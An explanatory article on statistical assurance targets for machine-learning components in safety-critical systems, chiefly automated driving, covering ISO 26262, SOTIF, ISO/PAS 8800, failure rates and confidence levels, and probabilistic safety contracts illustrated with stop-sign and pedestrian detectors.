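# Statistical assurance targets in AI safety arguments

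## Safety claims, risk and evidence

A statistical assurance target is a numerical limit on how often a system may behave unsafely, stated with how confident its developers are that the system stays within that limit. Developers use such targets mainly for systems that contain machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. They can't test such a program on every input it will meet, so they test it on a large sample and argue from the results that it fails rarely enough. For example, they might claim that a detector fails at most once in 500 cases, with 95% confidence.

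Engineers have taken the method furthest in automated driving, where regulators now want manufacturers to argue for the safety of the whole system. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that an automated driving system "poses no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). The January draft also set the level of a competent and careful human driver as the minimum (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Neither standard is numerical. Translating "unreasonable" into a number, and then demonstrating that a particular car meets it, requires some specialist terms, most of which safety engineers already used.

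### Harm, hazard and risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

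Suppose a self-driving car enters a junction because its software missed the stop sign. Exposure depends on how many stop signs the car meets. A missed sign may not lead to a collision, because a driver on the crossing road may brake in time or the road may be empty. The severity of a collision depends largely on speed. How often the software misses stop signs is therefore only one component of the risk.

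Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers have applied all their safety measures. ISO/IEC hold that every product has some, so they define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a particular context, based on the current values of their society. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", as quoted in *ISO 26262 용어*, an online glossary of its terms. For most purposes, the choice between "intolerable", "unacceptable" and "unreasonable" matters little (ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms). Each term allows some risk but doesn't specify how much.

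ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which they call a misunderstanding. They advise committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody reads the name as a guarantee.

### Assurance arguments

If safety means staying under a threshold, somebody has to argue that a system stays under it, and somebody else has to be able to check that argument. An assurance argument is a structured, reviewable argument from evidence to a claim about a system. Together with its evidence and documents, it forms a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) adopts a definition that limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a driving system on dry motorways therefore does not cover the same system on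 icy village streets.

A stop-sign detector makes a convenient example. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work out a requirement for one, starting from the whole vehicle. They ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Knowing how many stop signs the car should meet in 1,000 miles, they can turn this into an acceptable probability of missing any single sign. But the detector works on video, so it sees each sign in many frames, and the part of the car that decides when to brake gets several chances to notice it. Taking the frame rate and the braking logic into account, they arrive at a requirement on the detector alone: it must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. The distance has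 to leave room for a comfortable stop, given the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. (They give the route and the result but no arithmetic in between, so the 95% is best read as an illustration.)

An argument that a detector meets this requirement might start with the claim that, on the roads the car will use, the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of such frames. The evidence is a test on labelled video that the developers kept out of training, in which the detector did somewhat better than 95%. The reasoning is that the test video resembles what the camera will see on the road, so the test result is a fair guide to how often the detector will find the sign in use. The argument also assumes, among other things, that the camera works and that the test video was labelled correctly.

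Getting from "the detector finds the sign" to "the car stops" requires further assumptions. If the manufacturer later raises the car's top speed, the test results and the claim about the detector still hold, but 80 metres may no longer be enough to stop in. A reviewer wants the assumptions written down next to the evidence because a wrong assumption can invalidate the argument without changing the test results.

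### How a model learns, and why it errs

Developers train the stop-sign detector by supervised learning. They collect a training set of input-output pairs, in this case images and labels for what each image contains and where. Paterson and colleagues describe the aim as finding a function *h* that approximates an unknown function *f*, which maps every image to its correct label. The developers choose a general form for *h*, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels. They then train *h* by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss.

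The labels serve as the specification, because nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. It's doubtful that anyone could in terms a computer can use. A single frame of high-definition video is a list of more than six million numbers, and no engineer has a rule for getting from those numbers to "stop sign".

The drawback is that the labels cover only the images in the training set. Many functions fit all the training labels but disagree on other images, and there is no way to tell from the training data which function is right about those. Developers rely on the function generalising, which means doing well on new images as well as the training images. This often works, particularly when the new images resemble the training images. When the new images are different, the model still produces an answer, but it may be wrong.

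Paterson and colleagues list six features that could impair their road-sign detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. They give each feature only three or four settings, such as "none", "minor" and "severe" for damage, but this already gives 1,728 combinations for a training set to cover, before any variation in the road, the background or other traffic. The detector can miss a sign, mistake it for a give-way sign, or read a 30 mph limit as 60. It can also recognise a sign correctly but misjudge its location, so that a car on a motorway stops abruptly for a sign that applies only to the exit.

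### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers calculated failure rates long before they worked with neural networks, mostly for physical parts. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the distinction. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, as when a seal wears or a chip burns out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in specification, design or installation, and can be eliminated only by correcting that cause. The slides' examples of systematic failures include programming errors, valves installed the wrong way round, and a gas detector left covered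 after commissioning.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, puts both random hardware failures and systematic failures within the scope of functional safety. Failure rates, however, have traditionally described random failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the rates manufacturers report cover mainly random hardware failures, because a manufacturer can argue that its development process has kept systematic faults out. Users experience both kinds together, and the rates they see in operation are often higher than the reported rates.

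A learned model's mistakes are systematic, not the result of wear. If a self-driving car's model misses a road sign in an image, it will ordinarily miss the sign again when given the same image. A backup computer protects the car against a burnt-out chip, but if it runs a copy of the same model, both computers will miss the same sign at the same time.

Lundteigen and Rausand suggest how a model can have a failure rate of, say, one in 500 cases even if each failure is certain to happen whenever its conditions arise. A systematic fault lies dormant until some condition triggers it, and if that condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failures do too. The randomness comes entirely from the driving conditions. In an invented example, a detector misses one sign in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in fog. If 2% of the signs it meets are in fog, it misses about one sign in 500 overall.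 If the car moves to a place where that share is 4%, it misses about one in 340, although the software is unchanged.

A learned model's failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and it means little until the developers specify those surroundings. They usually do so by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to operate, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Writing a complete one is hard, and Paterson and colleagues describe how to assure its completeness as a subject of ongoing research. Even a complete list would not be enough to determine a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often each condition occurs, as the fog example shows.

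These failures are also systematic. A sign half hidden behind a branch looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses it in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. The stop-sign requirement lets the detector miss a sign in 5% of frames. If that figure is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it by finding 19 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth in every frame. The car would then drive straight past one stop sign in 20.

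### Failure rate and confidence

The two numbers in the claim "fails at most once in 500 cases, with 95% confidence" describe different things. "Once in 500 cases" is an upper limit on the model's failure rate, the number of safety-related failures per unit of exposure. The limit applies to the long run, not to any particular 500 cases. A model that fails exactly once in 500 cases on average would still have two or more failures in about a quarter of all runs of 500.

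The unit also needs stating, because "case" could mean a video frame, a stop sign or an hour of driving. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to have less than a 1% chance of reporting a non-existent stop sign in each frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector just inside that limit could report a phantom sign about every three seconds. A limit of 1% per journey would be much stricter. The per-frame limit may still be safe in a car that waits for several detections before it brakes.

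"With 95% confidence" describes the reliability of the procedure used to interpret the tests. Developers can't observe a model's true failure rate, only its results in a finite number of tests, and those results can make the model look more reliable than it is. For example, a model that fails once in 500 cases on average has more than a one-in-three chance of passing 500 tests without a failure. Developers therefore use a statistical procedure that calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the test results, with some allowance for luck. Suppose a hundred teams each tested the same model on a fresh sample of cases and applied this procedure at a 95% confidence level. Their limits would differ because their samples did, but on average at least 95 of the limits would be at or above the true failure rate. The rest would be too low because those teams happened to draw samples with unusually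 few failures, and no team could tell from its own results whether its limit was one of these.

The confidence level is different from the 95% in the stop-sign requirement, which is the share of frames that the detector gets right. Both figures are 95% only because people like that number. Retraining the model may change its failure rate, whereas more testing only gives the developers more information about that rate. The same test results can support either a strict limit with less confidence or a looser limit with more, so a claim is incomplete unless it states both the limit and the confidence level. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, reports that ISO's definition of a claim covers both limits on the value of a property and limits on the uncertainty about whether the value falls within them.

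Statistical confidence doesn't cover everything a reviewer might doubt. The same researchers use a scale of uncertainty that starts with randomness in the world, followed by the uncertainty that confidence intervals measure, then doubts about whether the evidence is complete and valid, and then doubts about whether anyone understands the system's structure. The hundred teams reach 95% confidence in the claim only if they all draw their test cases from the conditions it covers. If every team tested only in sunshine, the 95% confidence would apply only to a claim about sunny conditions.

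Anyone deciding whether to accept such a claim therefore has to settle exactly what the developer is claiming, how much failure is tolerable, and what evidence is enough.

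## What ISO 26262 claims, and why machine learning does not fit it

Before carmakers began to install learned models, they already had an established way of arguing that a vehicle's electronics were safe. They follow ISO 26262, which ISO adapted from IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Developers who follow it accept that something may go wrong, and they estimate how often hardware will fail. For software, they don't estimate a failure rate but argue that they specified the program correctly, built it carefully and checked it against the specification. This argument doesn't fit machine learning, because nobody can fully specify a task like recognising a pedestrian, and a model that learns the task will still make mistakes after its developers have done everything properly.

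### From a hazard to a line of code

The argument begins before anyone has designed the hardware or software. Part 3 of the standard covers this first phase, in which developers define the system, analyse its hazards and draw up a safety concept.

In an invented example, one hazard of an emergency braking system is that it brakes hard on a motorway when nothing is in the way. The developers rate this hazard on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly the event could injure people. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or other people nearby to prevent the harm.

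A rear-end collision at motorway speed can kill, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and a driver close behind has little chance of stopping. The hazard therefore gets the top rating on every scale, which makes it ASIL D, the strictest of the four automotive safety integrity levels. One step down on any scale would make it ASIL C, and further steps would lower it to B, then A, then "quality management", meaning the carmaker's normal quality control is enough.

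The developers assume that the braking system has malfunctioned and rate the consequences, so none of the three scales measures how often it malfunctions. The ASIL then determines how much work they must do to prevent the malfunction.

Next, developers write a safety goal, such as "the system shall not brake hard unless an obstacle blocks the road". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how they refine such a goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on individual pieces of hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. A final software requirement might be to discard any camera reading more than 200 milliseconds old, which is precise enough for a programmer to implement and test.

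Developers verify each stage of the design against the stage before it and test the finished software against its requirements. The safety case records the hazards, goals, refinement and results, so a reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Part of this argument is numerical. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) lists ISO 26262's limits on random hardware failures. The unit is the FIT, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as one failure per billion hours of operation.

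| Integrity level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Failure limit | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | none listed | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT | 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT | 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT | 10⁻⁸ |

The single-point fault metric is, roughly, the share of safety-related hardware faults that can't violate a safety goal on their own, because the design tolerates them or a safety mechanism catches them. The latent fault metric deals with faults that could stay hidden until a second fault occurs. The last two columns give limits on how often random faults may violate a safety goal despite these precautions. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, a system exactly at the ASIL D limit would violate its goal about three times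 a year across the fleet, and one at the ASIL B or C limit about 30 times.

This table has no row for software. Texas Instruments notes that both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 leave systematic failures out of the calculation, and every software fault is systematic. *AURIX™ MCU*, a guide from the chip maker Infineon to the analysis that produces these figures, also limits that analysis to hardware.

For software, ISO 26262 uses the ASIL to select development methods. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 of them in Part 6, including coding guidelines, design notations, ways of deriving test cases and measures of how much code the tests exercise. The higher the ASIL, the more strongly the standard recommends the more demanding methods. Salay and Czarnecki sum up the reasoning behind all 83 as the principle that sufficiently rigorous development can reduce the residual risk from software failures to an acceptable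 level. Programs have bugs and therefore error rates, as they point out, but the principle doesn't depend on anyone measuring those rates.

Under a rule called ASIL decomposition, developers may replace one ASIL D requirement with two redundant ASIL B requirements if sufficiently independent parts of the system implement them. This resembles multiplying two small probabilities to get a much smaller one, but nobody has stated either probability. The rule does not apply to the limits on random hardware failures.

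ISO 26262 accepts that a finished car carries some risk. ISO describes the purpose of the integrity levels as avoiding "unreasonable residual risk", which presupposes that some risk remains. The requirements contain the words "shall not" and no percentages because they are instructions to the developers. The claim about the finished car is that the remaining risk is small enough because the developers followed each instruction with the rigour its ASIL demands. Accepting that a machine learning component will sometimes fail therefore does not in itself lower the standard.

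Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to correct any software fault that violates a safety requirement. The standard gives them no acceptable error rate, such as one wrong output in 500, that would let them leave the fault in place. Developers of a learned model need such a rate because they release the model knowing that some of its outputs will be wrong.

### Where learning breaks the chain

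In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly compared software safety standards from several industries and found that they share a few principles. Developers must write requirements that address the software's contribution to each hazard, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down, and show that the software satisfies them. They must also find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the requirements missed. The last principle, numbered "4+1" because it applies to the other four, is that confidence that those four have been met should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk.

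Developers can still follow the first principle with a learned component. Paterson and colleagues, for example, derived a requirement for their detector from a rate of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. But unlike an ordinary software requirement, this one allows a certain share of errors.

The second principle is harder, even for conventional software. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in 1993, could not slow down and hit an embankment, killing two people. The high-level requirement was that the spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy until the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified terms, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed the thrust reversers to deploy only under the first condition.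 The aircraft touched down leaning to one side, on a runway so wet that the wheels didn't spin up. Neither condition held, and the pilot could not override the software. The software met its detailed requirements, but those requirements no longer matched the original intent.

An investigator could read the 12-ton condition and see what was wrong with it, but a learned detector contains no such condition. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, although they cite evidence that people need examples as well as rules to define a category like "pedestrian". A specification covers every input that fits its description, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas a training set may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. Successful training doesn't verify the detector either, because it shows only that the detector fits the training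 set.

A reviewer also cannot follow the chain backwards from a trained network to its requirements. Conventional source code implements requirements that a person can identify, but *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains that no individual parameter of a trained network corresponds to a requirement. The paper describes a partial remedy: dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. A reviewer can then check whether the developers covered, for example, a particular combination of weather and track, but still cannot see how the network reaches its answer.

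The third principle requires developers to produce evidence that the software satisfies its requirements. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods developers could still use under two conditions. They gave a method one point if the standard recommends it and two if it highly recommends it, then averaged the results over the four ASILs. If developers have no specification but can understand the implementation, they keep 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight. If they have a specification but can't understand the implementation, they keep 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods.

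A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so the loss in practice is probably larger than in either set of figures. But the scores weight methods by how strongly ISO recommends them, not by how many faults they catch. They measure how much of the standard developers can no longer apply rather than how much more dangerous the car becomes. Without calculating scores, Khlaaf (2023) similarly concludes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not transfer to learned models, and that researchers have not finished developing equivalents.

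Some methods can still be applied to neural networks but tell developers little. Branch coverage, in ISO's definition, is the percentage of a program's branches that a test executes. It is useful for conventional software, where an "if" statement creates two paths and a bug may be in the one nobody tested. A typical neural network has very few branches. It performs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether the image shows a child or an empty road. According to Thomas and Conrad, a single randomly chosen input can therefore reach a high level of code coverage. A developer could report high coverage and still know almost nothing about whether the network detects children.

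Functional tests on labelled images are more informative, but developers can't correct a failure the way they would in conventional software. When a conventional program fails, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and repeats the test, but a network that misses a pedestrian has no faulty line to correct. Its developers can add similar images to the training set and retrain it, but this changes parameters throughout the network and may make it miss a pedestrian it used to find. Even when retraining helps, some errors remain, so no version would meet a requirement that the detector "shall not miss a pedestrian".

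The fourth principle concerns hazardous behaviour that nobody anticipated, which also occurs in conventional software. In 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 leaving Perth behaved dangerously after a second accelerometer failed. The software had correctly ignored the first accelerometer since it failed four years earlier. Hawkins and colleagues recount that after a restart the software no longer treated that sensor as faulty and began to use it again. An analyst could examine the program's design, and might have foreseen this by considering every combination of failure and restart.

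For learned components, the usual search for development errors misses an important source of unsafe behavior. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives division by zero and mismatched pointers as examples of what software safety methods catch. Developers should apply these methods to the programs that train and run a model, but a model free of such bugs can still mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of specification or performance that makes a system behave unsafely even though nothing in it has broken.

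To establish confidence, ISO 26262 uses a rule that assigns a list of methods to each ASIL. The rule rests on long experience of which methods keep faults out of conventional code. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that standards writers can hardly extend such rules to machine learning. It proposes that developers instead choose measures for each case and argue that those measures are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that developers of a critical component need a near-complete understanding of its behaviour. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they think the rest of the system should depend on the learned part as little as possible.

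The two positions are partly compatible. Thomas and Conrad expect measures applied to the learned component alone to achieve only the lower integrity levels, and recommend adding conventional checks, dissimilar models or comparison with a map. But if the system still relies on the learned component at all, its developers have to say how much.

### An assurance case for a pedestrian detector

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, sketch such an argument for a neural network that detects objects in camera images as part of a collision avoidance system. They leave hardware failures and ordinary software errors to a separate argument, such as one under ISO 26262. Their top-level claim is that the residual risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable.

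To make this claim specific, the researchers write the detector's requirement as a template. The detector must locate people from a distance X1, with a sideways accuracy of X2, and its rates of missed and phantom people must be no higher than X3 and X4 respectively. These values may depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision, and they also depend on the rest of the car. If the detector only has to find people 10 metres ahead, the car must travel slowly enough to react within 10 metres. If X3 is fairly high, another part of the system must compensate for the misses. The researchers recommend writing such dependencies as contracts, in which each component's behaviour is guaranteed only while stated assumptions hold. Their assumptions include which objects the car will meet and how often, and whether the camera's resolution is good enough.

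They then argue over the possible causes of insufficiency, with a sub-claim for each:

- The training data reflect the environment in which the car will drive, including rare and dangerous situations.
- The detector copes when that environment changes, for instance when people start to drive differently around autonomous cars.
- It behaves consistently across critical situations. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the network confidently gives a different answer.
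- It tolerates differences between the computers that train it and the computer in the car.
- It tolerates changes to the car, such as a new lens or a camera mounted at another height.

As evidence, they suggest checks on how well the training data cover known scenarios, maps of which pixels influenced an answer, estimates of the network's uncertainty, and black-box tests. They present the case as an illustration, not a complete safety case.

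Unlike a bare accuracy figure, the list of causes gives a reviewer specific things to doubt, but it can't supply X3. A developer might support all five sub-claims convincingly and still not know whether the detector misses one person in 100 or one in 10,000. Only a measurement can establish the miss rate, and the measurement is of little use if one of the sub-claims is false. For example, a test on images from the old camera reveals little about the error rate with a new one.

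### Can deterministic software have a failure rate?

Some engineers object to attaching a failure rate to software because a program does not wear out as a chip does. Given the same input and internal state, it always produces the same output, which is either right or wrong. On this view, the probability that the program fails on a given input is zero or one, and any figure in between only describes somebody's ignorance. A trained network is usually deterministic too, so the same objection applies.

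The reply is that chance enters through the inputs, as with Lundteigen and Rausand's dormant fault. This applies to conventional programs too. Suppose a calendar program gives a wrong answer only on 29 February. Someone who opens it on a randomly chosen day has a 1 in 1,461 chance of getting that wrong answer, and someone who uses it only in summer will never see it.

Hardware failure rates also depend on use. ISO defines the base failure rate of a hardware element as its rate "in a given application use case", and a chip in a hot engine bay fails sooner than the same chip under a seat. Dependence on use is therefore not an objection in principle to software failure rates, but it does create a practical difficulty. Engineers can describe heat and operating hours with a few numbers, whereas describing everything a camera will see on a city street is much harder, and a software failure rate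 is only as good as the developers' knowledge of the inputs.

Leaving software without a failure rate also creates a problem. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, note that engineers typically specify the integrity of a whole safety-critical system, software included, in quantitative terms such as failure rates. If the software has no rate, the system total either omits it or relies on an unstated assumption that it never fails.

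If the reply is sound, it also applies to conventional software, yet ISO 26262 does without it there. One reason is that developers can usually repair a conventional fault once they know about it. A programmer who discovered the calendar bug would fix it rather than publish the figure of 1 in 1,461, which would no longer apply after the fix. Another reason is that the failure rates developers would want for the strictest functions are too low to confirm with ordinary testing. The first reason is much weaker for a learned detector, because some errors remain after every repair. The second still applies to the car as a whole, but less to the detector, whose permitted error rate per frame may be high enough to measure by testing.

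### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. A working camera whose software fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog hasn't malfunctioned in that sense. ISO wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for such cases. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)* (2023) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both standards express their tolerance for risk in the same words, but ISO 21448's method is closer to statistics.

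Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose an insufficiency, such as fog for a camera. They try to make the system safe in the hazardous scenarios they know about and to show that few unknown ones remain. To decide when they have done enough, they set an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The criterion is the level of risk that the system must not exceed, and the target is a measurable result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion. For the emergency braking system, the criterion might limit the number of dangerous false stops per million hours, and the target might be a number of test hours that the system must complete without a dangerous false stop. The standard has no universal figure for either, so developers have to choose their own and justify them.

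*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a case that needed both standards. Microphones in a car's wheel housings pick up tyre noise, a learned classifier uses it to decide whether the road is dry, and the car adjusts its chassis control accordingly. At first, other parts of the system limited the effect of a wrong answer so tightly that the classifier needed only normal quality management. When the developers wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the classifier, it had to meet an ASIL B requirement that it "shall not" report a dry road when the road isn't dry.

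The requirement is absolute, as is usual under ISO 26262. The team applied the ASIL B rules to the hardware and the conventional software, but had to extend the process to cover the classifier's accuracy. They listed what could change the sound, such as the tyre's rubber, pressure and size, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. Even for this simple function, there were too many combinations to test, so experts reduced them, for example by keeping only the smallest and largest tyres where they saw no reason for sizes in between to matter. Because the experts might have been wrong, the team also tested on real roads and revised the list when they couldn't use it to explain a result. The system reports a dry road only after combining samples from several sensors over several time steps, and it chooses "not dry" whenever the predictions conflict.

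Failing to recognise a dry road only makes the car too cautious, so the team could concentrate on false reports of a dry road. Not every system allows this simplification, since a car that brakes whenever it is unsure about a pedestrian creates the motorway hazard from the braking example. The researchers chose a comparatively simple function and a type of model whose workings experts could inspect, and they expect more complex techniques, such as those used in automated driving, to be harder to assure.

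Neither standard explains in detail how to develop a learned component. While ISO was still drafting the SOTIF standard, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it applied mainly to the vehicle as a whole and had no counterpart to the software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. ISO addressed this gap in 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (a document ISO can publish faster than a full standard) on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 covers random hardware errors and systematic errors in AI components and, as Thomas and Conrad report, "output insufficiencies", which are outputs that aren't good enough even though nothing is broken.

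ISO/PAS 8800 complements the two older standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the standard's lifecycle as iterative. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the safety requirements on the surrounding system, a definition of the inputs the component may receive, and an analysis of how it could fail. They also use insufficiencies discovered after release, so the requirements can change while the car is in use. In conventional development, such a change would usually indicate an earlier mistake.

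According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the specification also requires developers to break system-level safety metrics down into performance metrics for the AI component, but how to do this still needs research. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise finds that ISO/PAS 8800 establishes what developers must achieve but leaves open how they should verify and quantify it. Some researchers have started with quantification. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), for instance, emphasizes reliability claims and deriving numerical requirements for components from system safety targets. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign requirement is a small example of such a derivation. A different detector, or the same detector in a car with different brakes, would need a new derivation.

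## What it means to claim a minimum share of safe behaviour

A requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames does not specify, for example, how often each kind of frame occurs or how long the figure should hold. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton gives a compact way to write such requirements, starting with a contract that allows no failures and then relaxing it.

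### Two forms of the safety contract

A safety contract is a requirement of the form "whenever these assumptions hold, the output satisfies this guarantee". Burton writes the strict version as:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

*I* is the set of all inputs the system could receive, and *i* is any one of them, such as a camera image. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". *A*(*i*) is true if the input meets the assumptions, for instance that the camera is clean. *M<sub>S</sub>* is the machine learning system, which includes the trained model and any later processing that filters or corrects its answers. *M<sub>S</sub>*(*i*) is the system's output for input *i*. *G* is true if that output satisfies the guarantee, for instance if it marks every pedestrian within 50 metres.

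The system breaks this contract if it produces even one bad output on an input that meets the assumptions. Its outputs on other inputs don't count. Developers could therefore make the contract easier to satisfy by adding assumptions, for example that the system drives only on empty roads on sunny afternoons. Burton asks for a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and remain so during operation.

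He doesn't think anyone can prove the strict contract for a realistic system. His slides on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describe perfection as "neither achievable nor required" for a tolerable level of residual risk. His second version asks for a minimum probability of success:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

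*P<sub>ODD</sub>*(*i*) is the probability of meeting the input *i* in the operational design domain, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all inputs. The symbol ∧ means "and". The top of the fraction adds up the probabilities of the inputs that meet the assumptions and on which the system satisfies its guarantee. The bottom adds up the probabilities of all inputs that meet the assumptions. The fraction is therefore the probability that the system satisfies its guarantee when the assumptions hold. *AC*, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest acceptable value of that probability. (Engineers often state the criterion as a maximum failure rate instead. An *AC* of 0.998 is the same as a limit of one failure in 500.)

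Suppose that 90% of the stop signs a detector encounters are in clear weather, 7% in rain, 2% in fog and 1% in snow, and that the developers exclude snow by assumption. The detector finds every sign in clear weather and rain but none in fog. It breaks the strict contract because it misses the signs in fog. Under the second version, its probability of success is (0.90 + 0.07) / 0.99, or about 0.98, so it passes if *AC* is 0.95 and fails if *AC* is 0.99. Its performance in snow makes no difference.

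Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure in much the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong. Pai shows that for a yes-or-no classifier this is what machine learning researchers call the generalization error, if each wrong answer counts as one error and each right answer as none. The two quantities match provided safety engineers and machine learning researchers use the same inputs with the same probabilities.

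Those weights are the difficulty. Burton writes that nobody can perfectly characterise *P<sub>ODD</sub>* for a system as complex as automated driving. As a proxy, he uses a measured failure rate:

$$\lambda_{MS} = \frac{\#\{i \in I : A(i) \wedge \neg G(i, M_S(i))\}}{\#\{i \in I : A(i)\}}$$

The symbol # means "the number of", ¬ means "not", and *I* now stands for the distinct inputs that the developers measured. The rate λ<sub>MS</sub> is the number of failures divided by the number of valid tests, and the developers check whether 1 − λ<sub>MS</sub> is at least *AC*.

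The proxy has no probability weights, so every test input counts equally. Burton notes that this assumes all inputs are equally likely, and advises developers to choose test inputs that reflect the distribution they expect in operation. If the testers in the fog example collect 100 images each of clear weather, rain and fog, they will measure a failure rate of 33%, although the detector misses only 2% of signs in operation. If they collect no fog images, they will measure zero. Testers may have good reason to collect extra fog images, because they expect failures there, but they then need to know each condition's share of real driving and weight the results accordingly.

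### What a complete claim states

"The detector is 99.8% reliable" is too vague to check. A complete claim has seven parts, shown here for an invented stop-sign detector.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The detector reports a stop sign before the car is within 50 metres of it |
| Assumptions | The camera is clean and calibrated, and the sign is undamaged |
| Domain | Daytime driving in one city at up to 50 km/h, with that city's usual weather and traffic |
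| Unit of exposure | One stop sign that the car approaches |
| Bound | At most one failure in 500 |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until the software, the camera or the mix of driving conditions changes |

The guarantee takes the most work to write. Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial guarantee. Developers would have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong answers in a row the rest of the car can tolerate. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues insist in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* that the claim concern these defined safety requirements, not the model's performance in general. A high score on a public benchmark may have little to do with these requirements.

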